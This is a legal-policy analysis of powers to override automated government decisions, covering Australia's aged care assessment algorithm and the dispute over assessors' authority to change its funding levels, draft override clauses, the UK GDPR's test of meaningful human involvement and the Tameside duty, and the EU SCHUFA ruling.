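However broad the test for replacing a program's decision, it is useless if the staff who see the errors cannot apply it. Under Schedule 7 to the transitional Act, the secretary may delegate the substitution power to anyone the department engages, "whether as an employee or otherwise", and to the heads of Centrelink and Medicare, who can pass it on to their staff. The secretary must consider whether a more junior employee's position is senior enough, and whether someone from outside the public service has suitable qualifications. But only senior executives can receive the power to arrange for a program to make decisions.

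This is a sensible division. The choice of a program affects everyone whose case it will decide, whereas an override affects one person and depends mostly on knowing that person's file. The drafting guidance similarly advised drafters to make the power to arrange for a program non-delegable or confine it to senior officials. But Schedule 7 permits the secretary to delegate the power to override without requiring it. The secretary could keep the power, or delegate it and direct staff to refer every proposed increase to a manager, since delegates have to follow the secretary's directions. A parliament that wanted caseworkers to have the power would need to give it to them in the Act or require the secretary to delegate it.

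The drafter must next decide whether to require the official to consider requests. Schedule 5 uses only "may", and the Office of Parliamentary Counsel left the question to agencies. If officials had to consider every request, thousands of people might write in whenever a program gave them less than they hoped for. A drafter can limit the duty to requests that identify a particular error, and to one request for each decision unless there is new information. Halina would meet the first condition by pointing to the 4 on her form. The official would have to answer her within a set time but could still refuse her request.

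Whether an override may leave someone worse off is a harder question. The Migration Act's approach protects people who have arranged their lives around a decision, and it removes a reason to stay quiet about an error. It also leaves some people with money or permissions that the law does not give them, at the expense of taxpayers and perhaps other applicants. The agency may have a separate review power for those cases, with its own protections.

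In some fields, a decision that is more favourable to one person is less favourable to another. A lower child support assessment, for example, benefits the parent who pays but leaves the other parent with less money. If parliament added a substitution power to section 12A and confined it to favourable decisions, the registrar would have to choose which parent to favour. A drafter of child support law would do better to allow changes in either direction and require the official to hear from both parents first.

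For ordinary benefits, the best compromise is probably to backdate increases but not reductions. An official could raise Halina's level from the date of the original mistake, but could lower someone else's only from the date of the new decision, unless that person had knowingly given false information. This rule would have avoided the $1,600 debt in the earlier example.

The same approach works for time limits, because a limit on unfavourable changes alone gives people certainty and still lets an agency correct old underpayments. The drafting guidance asked agencies to consider a time limit on substituted decisions, and Schedule 5 has none. Without one, people might spend a payment and learn years later that an official had reduced it. But errors in code can go unnoticed for a long time. If a programmer discovered the words "more than four" after three years, a one-year limit on all changes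 would prevent the agency from using its override power to repay most of the people it had underpaid.

Written reasons would take an official only a few minutes. Halina could see from them whether the agency had understood her complaint, and someone reviewing the file could tell a corrected error from a favour. They would also help the staff who maintain the program, provided officials recorded whether the cause was wrong data, a departure from the law or something else. Schedule 5 already requires the department to report kinds of error every year, so it is odd that it does not require officials to write down what they found in each case.

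The last choice is who can review the new decision. The notice clause in Schedule 5 presupposes that the person can ask for reconsideration, and a separate clause preserves the Act's other provisions for review. The drafting guidance noted that if an Act requires the secretary to review other officials' decisions personally, and the secretary also made the substituted decision, someone has to decide who will review it. The guidance also suggested not using the program for reviews at all.

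A right of review may not correct a program's error if the reviewer has to use the program again. *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, a 2026 policy paper by the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney, described this problem in plans for the national disability insurance scheme. Drawing on press reports, the paper said the tribunal would only be able to send the applicant for a new assessment, after which staff would enter the answers into the same program. If the fault was in the code, the applicant could win the appeal and receive the same result. Chaney proposed that an external reviewer should be able to remake high-risk decisions without the program.

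### A standard framework for federal agencies

If parliament enacted standard clauses, agencies would not have to settle these questions separately for each Act. The Attorney-General's Department has been working on such a framework, and the Office of Parliamentary Counsel described its intended design in November 2025. It would resemble the Regulatory Powers (Standard Provisions) Act 2014, whose clauses apply when another Act triggers them. New bills would then need little drafting of their own. Older provisions such as section 6A would presumably not be covered until parliament amended them to trigger the framework.

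When the office updated its guidance on 5 March 2026, it removed that description and the sentence saying that a substitution power was expected. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) still calls for safeguards in bills but refers agencies to the Attorney-General's Department for the current requirements. It also still includes a question for agencies about how "the provisions allowing substitution of decisions" will fit with ordinary review, which suggests that such provisions are still usual and that the government has not given up on override. But people outside government no longer have a clear public statement of the expected standard to compare a bill with.

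The Attorney-General's Department asked the public about safeguards between November 2024 and January 2025 and received 41 public submissions. Its summary, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, lists clear pathways for human intervention among the main themes, including for the "substitution of incorrect decisions". That wording is closer to the narrow test in Schedule 5 than to "correct or preferable", but a summary of other people's views is weak evidence of what the department will draft.

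*Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (Pollock, 2026) reported on 21 July 2026 that the government had made the framework one of its AI safety priorities, with the Attorney-General in charge. In September, when the government had still not introduced any reforms, a spokesperson for the Attorney-General told the Kyabram Free Press that the department was "continuing to consult widely" (*Push for path to appeal computer determined health care*).

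Chaney introduced her own Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill on 7 September. According to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, it would carry out two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission, for a legal framework and a body to monitor automated decisions. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) lists the bill's main elements as transparency about where agencies use programs, mandatory human oversight and override for high-risk decisions, and a right to fast review. The Kyabram Free Press reports that the Commonwealth Ombudsman would oversee a public register of automated systems, and that agencies would have to tell people when a program had decided their case.

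For high-risk uses, the policy paper behind the bill goes further than Schedule 5 and proposes that a human should be "required to check" the program's decision as well as permitted to change it. Under Schedule 5 an official may correct an error but need not look for one. A duty to check would deal with the secretary's excuse that nobody had raised the case. It would also give up much of the time that automation saves, which is presumably why Chaney confines it to high-risk uses. The public might want broader checks. In a survey of Chaney's electorate with 761 responses, nearly 85% supported human oversight of all decisions.

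Much would depend on what counts as high risk. The paper's examples are complex decisions, uses with minimal human oversight, and decisions that significantly affect someone's rights, such as cancelling a welfare payment. The program set Halina's payment $80 a week too low but didn't cancel it, and an agency might classify that as routine. The oversight criterion could also backfire, because an agency might add a cursory human check and then argue that the program was no longer high risk.

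Chaney also criticises the government's late remedy for aged care because it applies only to cases that are "clearly incorrect". This is a good objection to any override provision with the same limit, because a delegate who has read the whole file and thinks a result is probably wrong should be able to replace it even if the error isn't obvious.

The bill is unlikely to pass soon. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a site that tracks the Australian parliament, lists no stage after the second reading, on the day the bill was introduced, and the Kyabram Free Press reported that the government was unlikely to support it. Until one of the two frameworks becomes law, drafters will have to answer the questions in the table separately for each new Act.

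| Drafting choice | Failure it guards against | Does Schedule 5 include it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test the result, not whether the program malfunctioned | An official cannot correct a result that came from wrong data | Yes |
| Cover decisions that are "not preferable" | A harsh but lawful answer stands where a better one was available | No |
| Give the power to staff who handle the files | The person who sees the error cannot correct it | Permitted but not required |
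| Require an official to consider requests | The agency ignores a letter that identifies the error | No |
| Backdate only favourable changes | A correction leaves someone in debt | No |
| Set a time limit for unfavourable changes | People can never rely on a decision | No |
| Require written reasons | The cause of the error goes unrecorded | No |
| Allow review of the new decision | An official replaces a right decision with a wrong one | Yes, by reconsideration |
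| Report overrides alongside the program's total decisions | A small number of corrections looks like accuracy | Overrides only |

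## Deciding who may override: Australia's aged care assessments

Australia's Aged Care Act 2024 lets the head of the aged care department replace a program's incorrect decision, using a power much like the one in Schedule 5. But the assessors who visit older people at home cannot change a funding level that they think is wrong. This is partly because they do not hold the power, but more importantly because a level can be a poor match for someone's needs and still be correct in law.

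### From an assessor's answers to a funding level

The *Aged Care Act 2024* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) began on 1 November 2025, together with Support at Home, the federal scheme that pays for care in people's own homes. Chapter 2 of the Act sets out the steps for getting help under the scheme: an assessment of needs, approval for particular services, a classification level, a priority category and the allocation of a place. The classification level determines how much funding a person gets, and the priority category affects how long they wait for it.

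An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire. Assessors work for organisations under contract to the department, which awarded $1.5 billion in five-year contracts in December 2024, according to the ANAO. The tool includes 11 clinically validated tests, such as those for memory and mobility, and the assessor uses the ones relevant to the case.

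An algorithm then uses three layers of analysis to turn the answers into a level. The first identifies what the person can and cannot do. The second considers how much of the necessary help they already get, for instance from a spouse. The third considers what the department calls compounding factors, which make one person's care more complex than that of someone otherwise similar. For example, if two men need help to shower and have no one to give it, but one also has early dementia, the third layer might put him on a higher level. The department described these layers in briefing notes of October 2025. It later released the notes under freedom of information law, along with Blackwood's *Dot points on override* (2025), an email by the official in charge of the assessment branch.

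The result is one of eight Support at Home levels, a place in a separate home support program, or a finding that the person is not eligible for ongoing help at home. The level numbers can mislead because the old system had only four levels. The petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* describes a person with a brain tumour who went from level 3 of four to level 3 of eight after a reassessment. The person's partner, who wrote the petition, calls the new level a fraction of the old support and says the couple can no longer afford the physiotherapy that keeps the person walking.

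The ANAO describes the algorithm as rules-based, which fits the first two layers better than the third. The third layer, the compounding factors, uses regression equations, which weight each factor and add up the results. The weights presumably come from data on earlier assessments, so the tool combines written rules with something closer to machine learning.

EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reported that a separate algorithm sets the priority category. Priority matters because the government limits the number of places. Under the Federal Register of Legislation's *Aged Care and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2025* (2025), the minister sets a method for calculating how many places are available, including at each level. The method may depend on how much of the year's budget is left. Someone assessed at the right level but given too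 low a priority could therefore wait a long time for funding the department agrees they need.

### A power to override and a rule against using it

Blackwood's email explained that assessment delegates decide classification levels under section 78 of the Act, and that they must follow the "criteria, methods or procedures prescribed by the rules". Section 86 has almost the same wording for priority categories. After receiving a report on someone's priority, the System Governor "must establish a priority category" using whatever criteria, methods or procedures the rules contain. Parliament passed that version of section 86 in September 2025, before the Act took effect.

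The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Statement on automated administrative actions* says that senior executives have arranged, under section 582, for programs to decide ongoing home-support levels, priority categories and the order in which people receive places. It also explains that section 583 requires a public statement about these arrangements, much as Schedule 5 does. The published details are mostly section numbers, so an older person could learn from them that an algorithm sets the level of support, but not how.

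*Automating administrative processes*, a public guide to the law from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, says that the System Governor or a delegate "can always override" an incorrect automated action, and presents this as a protection against faults in the process. But in briefing notes on 31 October 2025, the day before the Act began, the department told assessment organisations that assessors must accept whatever ongoing home-support level the tool produced.

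The two statements may be compatible because an assessor employed by a contractor is not among the possible delegates. The guide says the System Governor can delegate the automation of administrative action to the department's senior executives, the heads of Centrelink and Medicare, and the secretary of Veterans' Affairs. If the limit on who can be a delegate were the whole explanation, though, an assessor who thought a level was wrong could send the file to a senior executive and ask for a correction.

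The department gave assessors a different reason. According to the briefing notes, section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 sets "prescriptive" criteria for each level, so nobody may recommend or approve an ongoing level other than the tool's. On this view, the law requires the level that the method produces, even if a clinician disagrees.

Suppose an assessor visits a widow and answers every question accurately, and the algorithm assigns the widow level 3, but the assessor believes from long experience that she needs level 5. If the rules make the algorithm's method the legal method, level 3 is the correct level, and a senior executive who opened the file would find no error to override. Halina is in the same position when she has seizures on two days a week and the regulation counts days.

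A wrong answer in the questionnaire, like the clerk's misreading of Halina's form, would make the level incorrect in law as well. The department requires an assessment delegate who identifies such an error to request a correction within 42 days of the original decision.

The Ombudsman's findings fit this explanation. EconoTimes reported that, in the Ombudsman's view, current law gives assessors no authority to replace the tool's decisions. The Ombudsman recommended a law letting assessment delegates substitute a decision if the outcome was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. Those grounds are wider than incorrectness, and there would be less need to legislate for them if the existing power already covered a level that was lawful but unsuitable.

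The department's reasoning may not hold for the algorithm's third layer. In an internal email of 19 October 2025, an official wrote that the Rules set out the first two layers but do not specify the regression equations. If so, the Rules alone do not seem to make the final result the only lawful one, unless they adopt the equations by reference. A senior executive with the power to override might then have more freedom over compounding factors than the department told its assessors. The department said its instructions rested on clear legal guidance, but outsiders cannot check this because it withheld legal advice from the documents it released.

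The Act also seems to allow more than the Rules do. Its phrase "criteria, methods or procedures" could include a procedure in which a second clinician reviews an unusual case and sets a different level. If that reading is right, the government could create an exception by amending the Rules, without a bill. The kind of legislation the Ombudsman recommended would still have an advantage, because a later minister could not remove it by changing the Rules.

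The department has also been inconsistent about who makes the decision. Blackwood's email of 14 October 2025 described assessment delegates as deciding the level. The department's published statement says that these decisions are automated and that delegates make only the other classification decisions. The briefing notes call the tool's output a recommendation that the assessor must accept, which makes it in effect an automated decision. How the decision is described affects accountability, because a delegate who supposedly made it could have to justify a level that they had no freedom to change.

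### How the tool came to have the last word

The tool began as a response to the royal commission on aged care, which in February 2021 recommended a new aged care program and a single assessment process. In April 2023 the department started a three-month trial that collected 22,002 assessments, which the department planned to use to design a system for classifying people's needs.

The department asked the consulting firm Taylor Fry whether the trial data was good enough for this purpose. The firm examined whether the data was complete, whether the tests in the tool measured what they were supposed to, and whether the sample might contain people with unusually high or low needs. It did not review the models the department was building from the data.

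Taylor Fry's report, which the department released with Blackwood's email, also excluded from its scope the question of whether the system would perform well enough to remove a human from the funding decision. The reviewers understood that substantial testing would come first and would help determine how far a human kept final responsibility. They assessed the data mainly for a system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without directly determining funding. They thought it prudent to run such a system for a period without financial consequences.

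The review found some gaps in the data. Assessors had used a depression scale and two incontinence scales in fewer than 3% of assessments, or at most about 660 people for each. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because few participants met the criteria for those tests. It was more worrying that assessors rarely used tests of memory and thinking, including the Kimberley Indigenous Cognitive Assessment, in the first half of the trial, and the department had to remind them that these tests were important. The early neglect of the Kimberley test is a bad sign because the department's later briefing ruled out overrides for First Nations people and pointed assessors to culturally appropriate tests within the tool.

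The department seems to have followed part of the advice about testing. It told the Ombudsman that more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25 had informed changes to the algorithm. But the Ombudsman noted that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Assessments under the old arrangements could help the department adjust the algorithm, but could not show how it would perform once its result was final.

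In October 2025, with the new Act about to start, officials discussed when an assessor could override the tool's result. The department included the rules in version 8.1 of the assessment manual, released on 31 October. Assessors could override the tool to recommend short-term help, such as restorative or end-of-life care, or to recommend residential care. They could not override it to move someone between ongoing home-support levels, for example from level 3 to level 4.

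The message announcing the manual said it would "clarify" when assessors could override, but the briefing notes said that the circumstances "are now limited". One question for which the department prepared an answer stated that the department was removing assessors' ability to exercise clinical judgement, and asked how anyone would know that the algorithm gave the correct outcome. The suggested answer was that the algorithm was built on data from over 22,000 assessments, that assessors used their judgement in completing the tool, and that the department would monitor the results. The size of the dataset offers some reassurance about how the department built the algorithm, but it does not show how often the levels are right.

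The petition's author, citing other emails released under freedom of information law, says the department warned the minister, Sam Rae, three days before the scheme began that assessors would have no power to override. If that is accurate, he went ahead knowing about the restriction.

The override button remained on the assessors' screens after the change. Assessors who used it had to give a reason, and the department planned to monitor its use and raise improper overrides with assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts. It promised to be supportive and educational while everyone adjusted. Even so, the organisations would have had good reason to discourage overrides. Under a different policy, the department could have used the assessors' explanations to learn which kinds of people the algorithm was placing too low.

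### Complaints, an inquiry and a bill

People who disagreed with their level had 28 days after receiving the decision to ask the department to reconsider it. By late March 2026, about 800 people had requested reviews of their Support at Home assessments, according to a commentary in Aged Care Insite. The commentary also cited media reports of people whose funding fell after reassessment even though their needs had increased. A reviewer can correct a wrong answer in the questionnaire, but if the department is right about the Rules, a reviewer who finds the answers accurate must assign the same level as the tool did.

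The Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation in April. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) welcomed it on behalf of people with motor neurone disease, a progressive illness that destroys the nerves controlling movement. The charity worried that the Ombudsman would examine only complaints, not the algorithm itself. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review.

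The Senate had already referred Support at Home to its Community Affairs References Committee on 4 November 2025, three days after the scheme began. The terms of reference, in the committee's *Support at Home Program* (2025), include co-payments, prices, financial hardship and the effects on hospitals and residential care. In July 2026 the committee received the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026), which listed the assessment tool among several features that were too often speeding up people's decline and their entry into residential care or hospital. It also listed rising prices and the structure of co-payments, so it does not show how much of the harm came from the algorithm.

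The Senate passed the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026 on 2 July 2026, before the committee had finished. The Australian Greens, who announced its passage in *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026), sponsored the bill with the opposition Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock. Only the governing Labor Party opposed it, according to *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*, a release by The Nationals, one of the Coalition parties.

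The bill would let a qualified assessor overturn the tool's result if the assessor believes it understates someone's needs or priority, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. This would give the power to the person who has met the applicant. Parliament can make this change, although a new edition of the manual could not, because an Act prevails over rules made under it. On that description, the power works only in the applicant's favour, like the one in the Migration Act, so an assessor could use it to raise the widow to level 5.

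### What the Ombudsman examined

The Ombudsman published the investigation's results on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes, the report's main finding was that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. The Ombudsman criticised the lack of authority to override the tool, and also the public information about it, which did not adequately explain how answers produce results. The department had also not complied with two of the Robodebt royal commission's recommendations.

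The Ombudsman wrote that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, the department official who discussed the regression equations had written that the algorithm was not a black box model and that independent experts could examine it. Both could be right, because the equations may be simple enough for an expert to follow, but the expert would first need access to them. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the report. The Ombudsman welcomed this but thought it unclear whether outsiders could use the information to reproduce a person's result.

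The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were right or establish how often people received a wrong one. The finding of unreasonable administration therefore concerns how the department ran and explained the system, and does not show whether the algorithm is usually right.

Other figures do not show how often the tool gets a person's level wrong. Ageing Australia, an industry body, said it had more than 150 examples of people receiving incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite. Those examples and the 800 or so review requests are enough to justify an investigation. But an organisation that collects errors will find some even if they are rare, and some people who ask for a review will have been given the right level. Many others may never have known that their level was wrong. A useful estimate would need independent clinicians to assess a random sample of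 people without seeing the tool's results.

### The arguments over the assessors' judgement

The government's best argument is that an older person's funding should not depend on which assessor visits or how persuasive the applicant is. The department says its algorithm gives the same funding to people with similar characteristics and needs. Rae has defended the reforms by saying that A$4 billion was wrongly allocated under the previous system. The commentary in Aged Care Insite says this may well be true, but that older people also need a system they can understand and challenge.

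If Rae's figure is right, the old system made expensive mistakes, and returning to it would be a poor remedy. But the figure does not show that the new system makes fewer mistakes. Consistency is also less valuable when the results are wrong. An algorithm that gives too little weight to dementia, for example, will consistently underfund people who have it.

Limited money is another reason for caution. The department told the Ombudsman that aged care funding is limited and that a standard method helps to share it fairly. The minister's method can tie the number of places to the remaining budget, so raising many people's levels could leave others waiting longer unless parliament provided more money. This is a real drawback of a power that only increases funding. But the Inspector-General's submission points out that people who deteriorate for lack of help at home may need residential care,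 which puts more pressure on the same budget.

The department also argues that assessors still have a great deal of influence, because the algorithm depends on the answers they enter. For example, an assessor decides whether someone can shower safely or is only insisting that they can. This is true, but it weakens the argument from consistency, because two assessors can still produce different levels for the same person by answering differently.

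It also affects who gets the blame. In The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, the independent member of parliament Monique Ryan said the department had "missed the point" by attributing inappropriate results to human assessors. It is fair to hold assessors responsible for careless entries, but blaming them for the level that follows from accurate answers would be a clear case of Elish's moral crumple zone. The arrangement may also tempt assessors to exaggerate an answer to reach the level they think is right. This would be a hidden override and would leave a false description of the person's needs on file.

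Critics doubt the tool's accuracy as well as its finality. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* argued that each of the 11 tests has its own error rate and that the errors compound when the tool combines the tests. The argument is only partly convincing. If an assessor used all 11, and each was independently right 95% of the time, the chance that all were right would be only 57%. But assessors often need only some of the tests, opposite errors can cancel out, and a small error may not change a person's level.

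The same article's stronger point is that no studies have tested how well combined assessments predict the services people go on to use and how they fare. It adds that the algorithm may systematically give less funding than experts would, because it underestimates cognitive, safety and complex needs. The concern about cognitive needs is plausible because the first half of the 2023 trial produced little data on memory and thinking, though the later assessments may have filled the gap.

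Nobody has yet shown that assessors' overrides would be more accurate than the tool. An assessor who has spent an hour with someone can see things that the questions miss, but may also be swayed by sympathy. Evidence on this would strengthen the case for allowing overrides in ordinary cases, though the case for allowing them in unusual ones depends less on it. The department's briefing notes included a question about whether the algorithm could consider hardship or other extenuating circumstances, and the answer only described the three layers. Anything those layers omit cannot affect the result, and the present rules do not let assessors add it.

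### Where the proposals stand

The override bill is still not law. It must pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority, and the petition's author says the government is blocking it there.

In late November 2026 the Senate committee also backed a change, recommending that clinicians be able to override the assessment algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). In *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, Yesil (2026), a doctor who writes about medical AI, described the committee's document as an interim report that called for immediate legislation. Yesil also warned that a power to override would not fix the software that produced the mistakes.

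The government prefers a narrower remedy. The department only noted the Ombudsman's recommendation and pointed to an escalation process for complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. This route appears to be the remedy Kate Chaney criticised because it would help only in "clearly incorrect" cases.

| Power | Who could use it | When | Position in early December 2026 |
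| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Override under the Aged Care Act | The System Governor or a delegate | The automated action is incorrect | In force |
| Restoring Human Override bill | A qualified assessor | The assessor believes the tool has under-identified needs or priority | Passed the Senate but not law |
| The Ombudsman's proposal | An assessment delegate | The outcome is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests | The department has noted it |
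| Exceptional-circumstances route | A reviewer, not the assessor acting alone | The circumstances are exceptional | Expected in January 2027 |

The new route could help the widow on level 3 only if the reviewer may choose a level other than the one the algorithm calculates from her answers. As the department reads the Rules, this would require changing the Rules or the Act. Without such a change, the reviewer could correct a mistaken answer, which the department's procedures already allow, but would have to leave her on level 3 if every answer was accurate.

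Restricting overrides to exceptional cases would limit the cost and preserve most of the consistency the government wants. But if the algorithm underfunds a large group of people in the same way, the restricted override would do little for them, because their cases would not be exceptional. The government has announced an independent review of how the tool sets levels and priorities, which could reveal such a group. The review is due to report in the first half of 2027, so the new route will probably start before anyone knows how many people need it.

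## What the law requires when an official adopts a program's recommendation

Assessors in Australia's aged care system cannot change the level that the tool produces. In many other systems, the program only recommends a result, and an official who is free to reject it makes the decision. This can leave the applicant with less legal protection, because many safeguards apply only to decisions in which no human was meaningfully involved. Those safeguards may not apply once an official has signed the decision.

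If British law applied to Halina's allowance and the program set her level by itself, the agency would have to give her information about the decision and let her ask for a human to look at it. If the program instead recommended $150 and an official approved it without opening her form, the agency could answer that a human had already decided, leaving her with the same wrong amount and fewer rights.

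When an official signs off on a program's recommendation without affecting the outcome, lawmakers and courts can respond in two ways. They can treat the decision as automated despite the signature, which is roughly the approach of data protection law in Britain and the European Union. Or they can accept that the official made the decision and require the official to make it properly, as English administrative law does.

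### Britain's test of meaningful human involvement

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the rules on automated decisions in the UK GDPR, the British version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The new Articles 22A to 22D took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not cover earlier decisions, as the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

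Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if it was made with "no meaningful human involvement". The test is whether a person really took part in the decision or only approved the program's output. The Act leaves the phrase largely undefined, requiring only that anyone applying the test consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's health or behaviour.

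If a decision fails the test and has a legal or similarly significant effect, Article 22C requires the agency to give the person information about it. The agency must also let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

Failing the test has more serious consequences for an agency that handles disability claims, because Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that use health data or other sensitive information. Unless the person has explicitly consented, the decision must be required or authorised by law, or necessary for a contract, and the agency must also have grounds of substantial public interest for using the data. A British benefits agency could probably rely on the Social Security Act 1998, which lets a computer make its decisions, but it would still have to show the public interest. Other agencies may have no such statute. If their officials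 only rubber-stamp results, the decisions could be unlawful, and offering people a review afterwards would not make them lawful.

Article 22D also lets the Secretary of State, with parliament's approval, make regulations saying that particular kinds of case do or do not count as meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power to rule out a common form of token review, or to declare that a quick approval is enough.

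For now, most of the detail comes from *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance that the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), issued for consultation in March. The ICO expects the human to review the decision while they can still affect it, and to have the discretion and authority to change it. The human also needs enough training to understand the system's logic and limits, and should consider the data and factors behind the result. The ICO expects all of this for each person the agency makes a decision about.

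Several common arrangements fall short of that. Spot checks do not count, because they leave some decisions unchecked. Nor does the involvement of people who designed the system or only enter the data, so the clerk who typed in Halina's answers does not make the decision a human one. A review after the agency has applied the decision comes too late. A substitution power over a completed decision therefore cannot turn it into a human decision, although using the power could provide the human intervention that Article 22C requires.

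In the ICO's example of an arrangement that passes the test, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and a manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The manager may well agree with the system every time, but looking at the data before deciding is enough. The ICO wants organisations to keep a record of the review and decision. Its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that many organisations do not yet apply the test consistently.

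The ICO's draft guidance could exclude many government programs from the safeguards, because the ICO takes the view that a system which only applies a simple rule set by a human does not make a decision of its own. Its example is a business that chooses in advance which payment cards to accept. Halina's program compares her number of days with a threshold, so an agency might argue that whoever wrote the regulation made the decision and that the safeguards do not apply.

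That would be a poor reading, because whether a shop takes a type of card does not depend on the customer's circumstances, whereas somebody or something has to work out how much help Halina needs. Also, nobody with authority set the "more than four" rule in her program. But the draft's example of an automated benefits decision involves profiling, so it does not settle the point. The final guidance should settle it, since so much government automation runs on simple rules.

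The Act sets a separate, weaker threshold for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. The rule would not apply if an officer could have intervened but never looked at the file.

### The Tameside duty to make inquiries

When an official passes the ICO's test, Article 22C does not apply to the case, but the official must still comply with ordinary administrative law. One duty under that law comes from the House of Lords' 1976 decision in *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside Metropolitan Borough Council*. Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that this duty applies to officials who rely on AI.

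Tameside council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensive schools. Voters then elected a council that wanted to keep the grammar schools. This meant selecting pupils before the new school year, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The Secretary of State thought the new council was acting unreasonably and directed it to carry out the original plan.

Lord Diplock considered whether the Secretary of State, in giving that direction, had asked himself the correct question and had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The correct question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to proceed. It was not enough to ask whether the selection procedure was satisfactory. The Secretary of State knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection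 without them, and he lost the case.

Both questions apply to an official considering a program's recommendation. The legal test is whether Halina needs help on four or more days a week. An official who asks only whether $150 looks plausible, or whether the program is usually right, has asked a different question. The answer to the correct question is on Halina's form, and opening the form is surely a reasonable step.

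Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, reasonable inquiry should cover whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the individual case. How much an official needs to find out depends on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the system. This makes sense, because a risk score of 8 out of 10 is not much use to someone who does not know what it measures or how often it is wrong.

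English courts, however, mostly let the authority decide what inquiries to make, as the High Court explained in the *Plantagenet Alliance* case of 2014. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied that it had the necessary information, so an applicant cannot win just by showing that another check would have been sensible.

Paul Craig, an administrative law scholar, questions whether this standard is demanding enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision. He suggests closer review where AI puts fundamental rights at risk. Huq thinks the courts can keep the existing standard, because once an authority relies substantially on a system, information about that system may become central to a rational decision.

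Courts are more likely to accept Huq's version because it requires less of them, but it leaves applicants with a difficult case to prove. In *Balajigari* (2019), the Court of Appeal reaffirmed that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is for the authority to have the relevant information. Halina's four-day rule leaves no discretion, so she would do better to argue that the official got the rule or the facts wrong than that the official knew too little about the software. The argument about software is more useful where officials use a risk score to help them exercise judgement and nothing else on the file shows whether the score is right.

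It would also be unreasonable to expect each of 200 officials to test the program. The public authority is legally responsible, so it can test the program once and give its officials a page on the known weaknesses, such as errors in cases where people need help on exactly four days.

### Scores that another organisation relies on

EU law is stricter by default than Britain's. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that EU or national law authorises. A government agency will usually need legal authorisation, and the authorising law must contain suitable measures to protect people's rights. The ICO has described Britain's reform as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside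 Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

The word "solely" creates the same threshold problem as in Britain. European data protection authorities addressed it in 2017 guidelines that required human involvement to be more than a token review (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*).

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has since dealt with a case in which the score and the decision came from different organisations. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call *SCHUFA*, a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The woman, identified as OQ, asked the agency to tell her what data it held and to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms but, citing trade secrecy, refused to disclose the factors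 and their weights. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

The German court that referred the case to the Court of Justice saw a gap in this arrangement, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of a decision it had not made, and the lender could not explain logic it did not know. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court saw a risk that companies would otherwise circumvent Article 22 by calling the score preparatory, according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* reports that the judges also noted that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

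The reasoning applies easily to a welfare office that buys risk scores from a contractor. It fits less well where one agency both runs the program and employs the official, since that agency can explain the whole decision. But the agency could still avoid Article 22 by having the official sign the decision, and a court could ask how strongly the official drew on the recommendation.

How often an official agrees with an accurate program is weak evidence of whether the official checked its recommendations. If a program is right in 98 cases out of 100, an official who checks every file perfectly will agree with it 98 times, only two fewer than an official who checks nothing. A court would need other evidence, such as whether the official opened the files.

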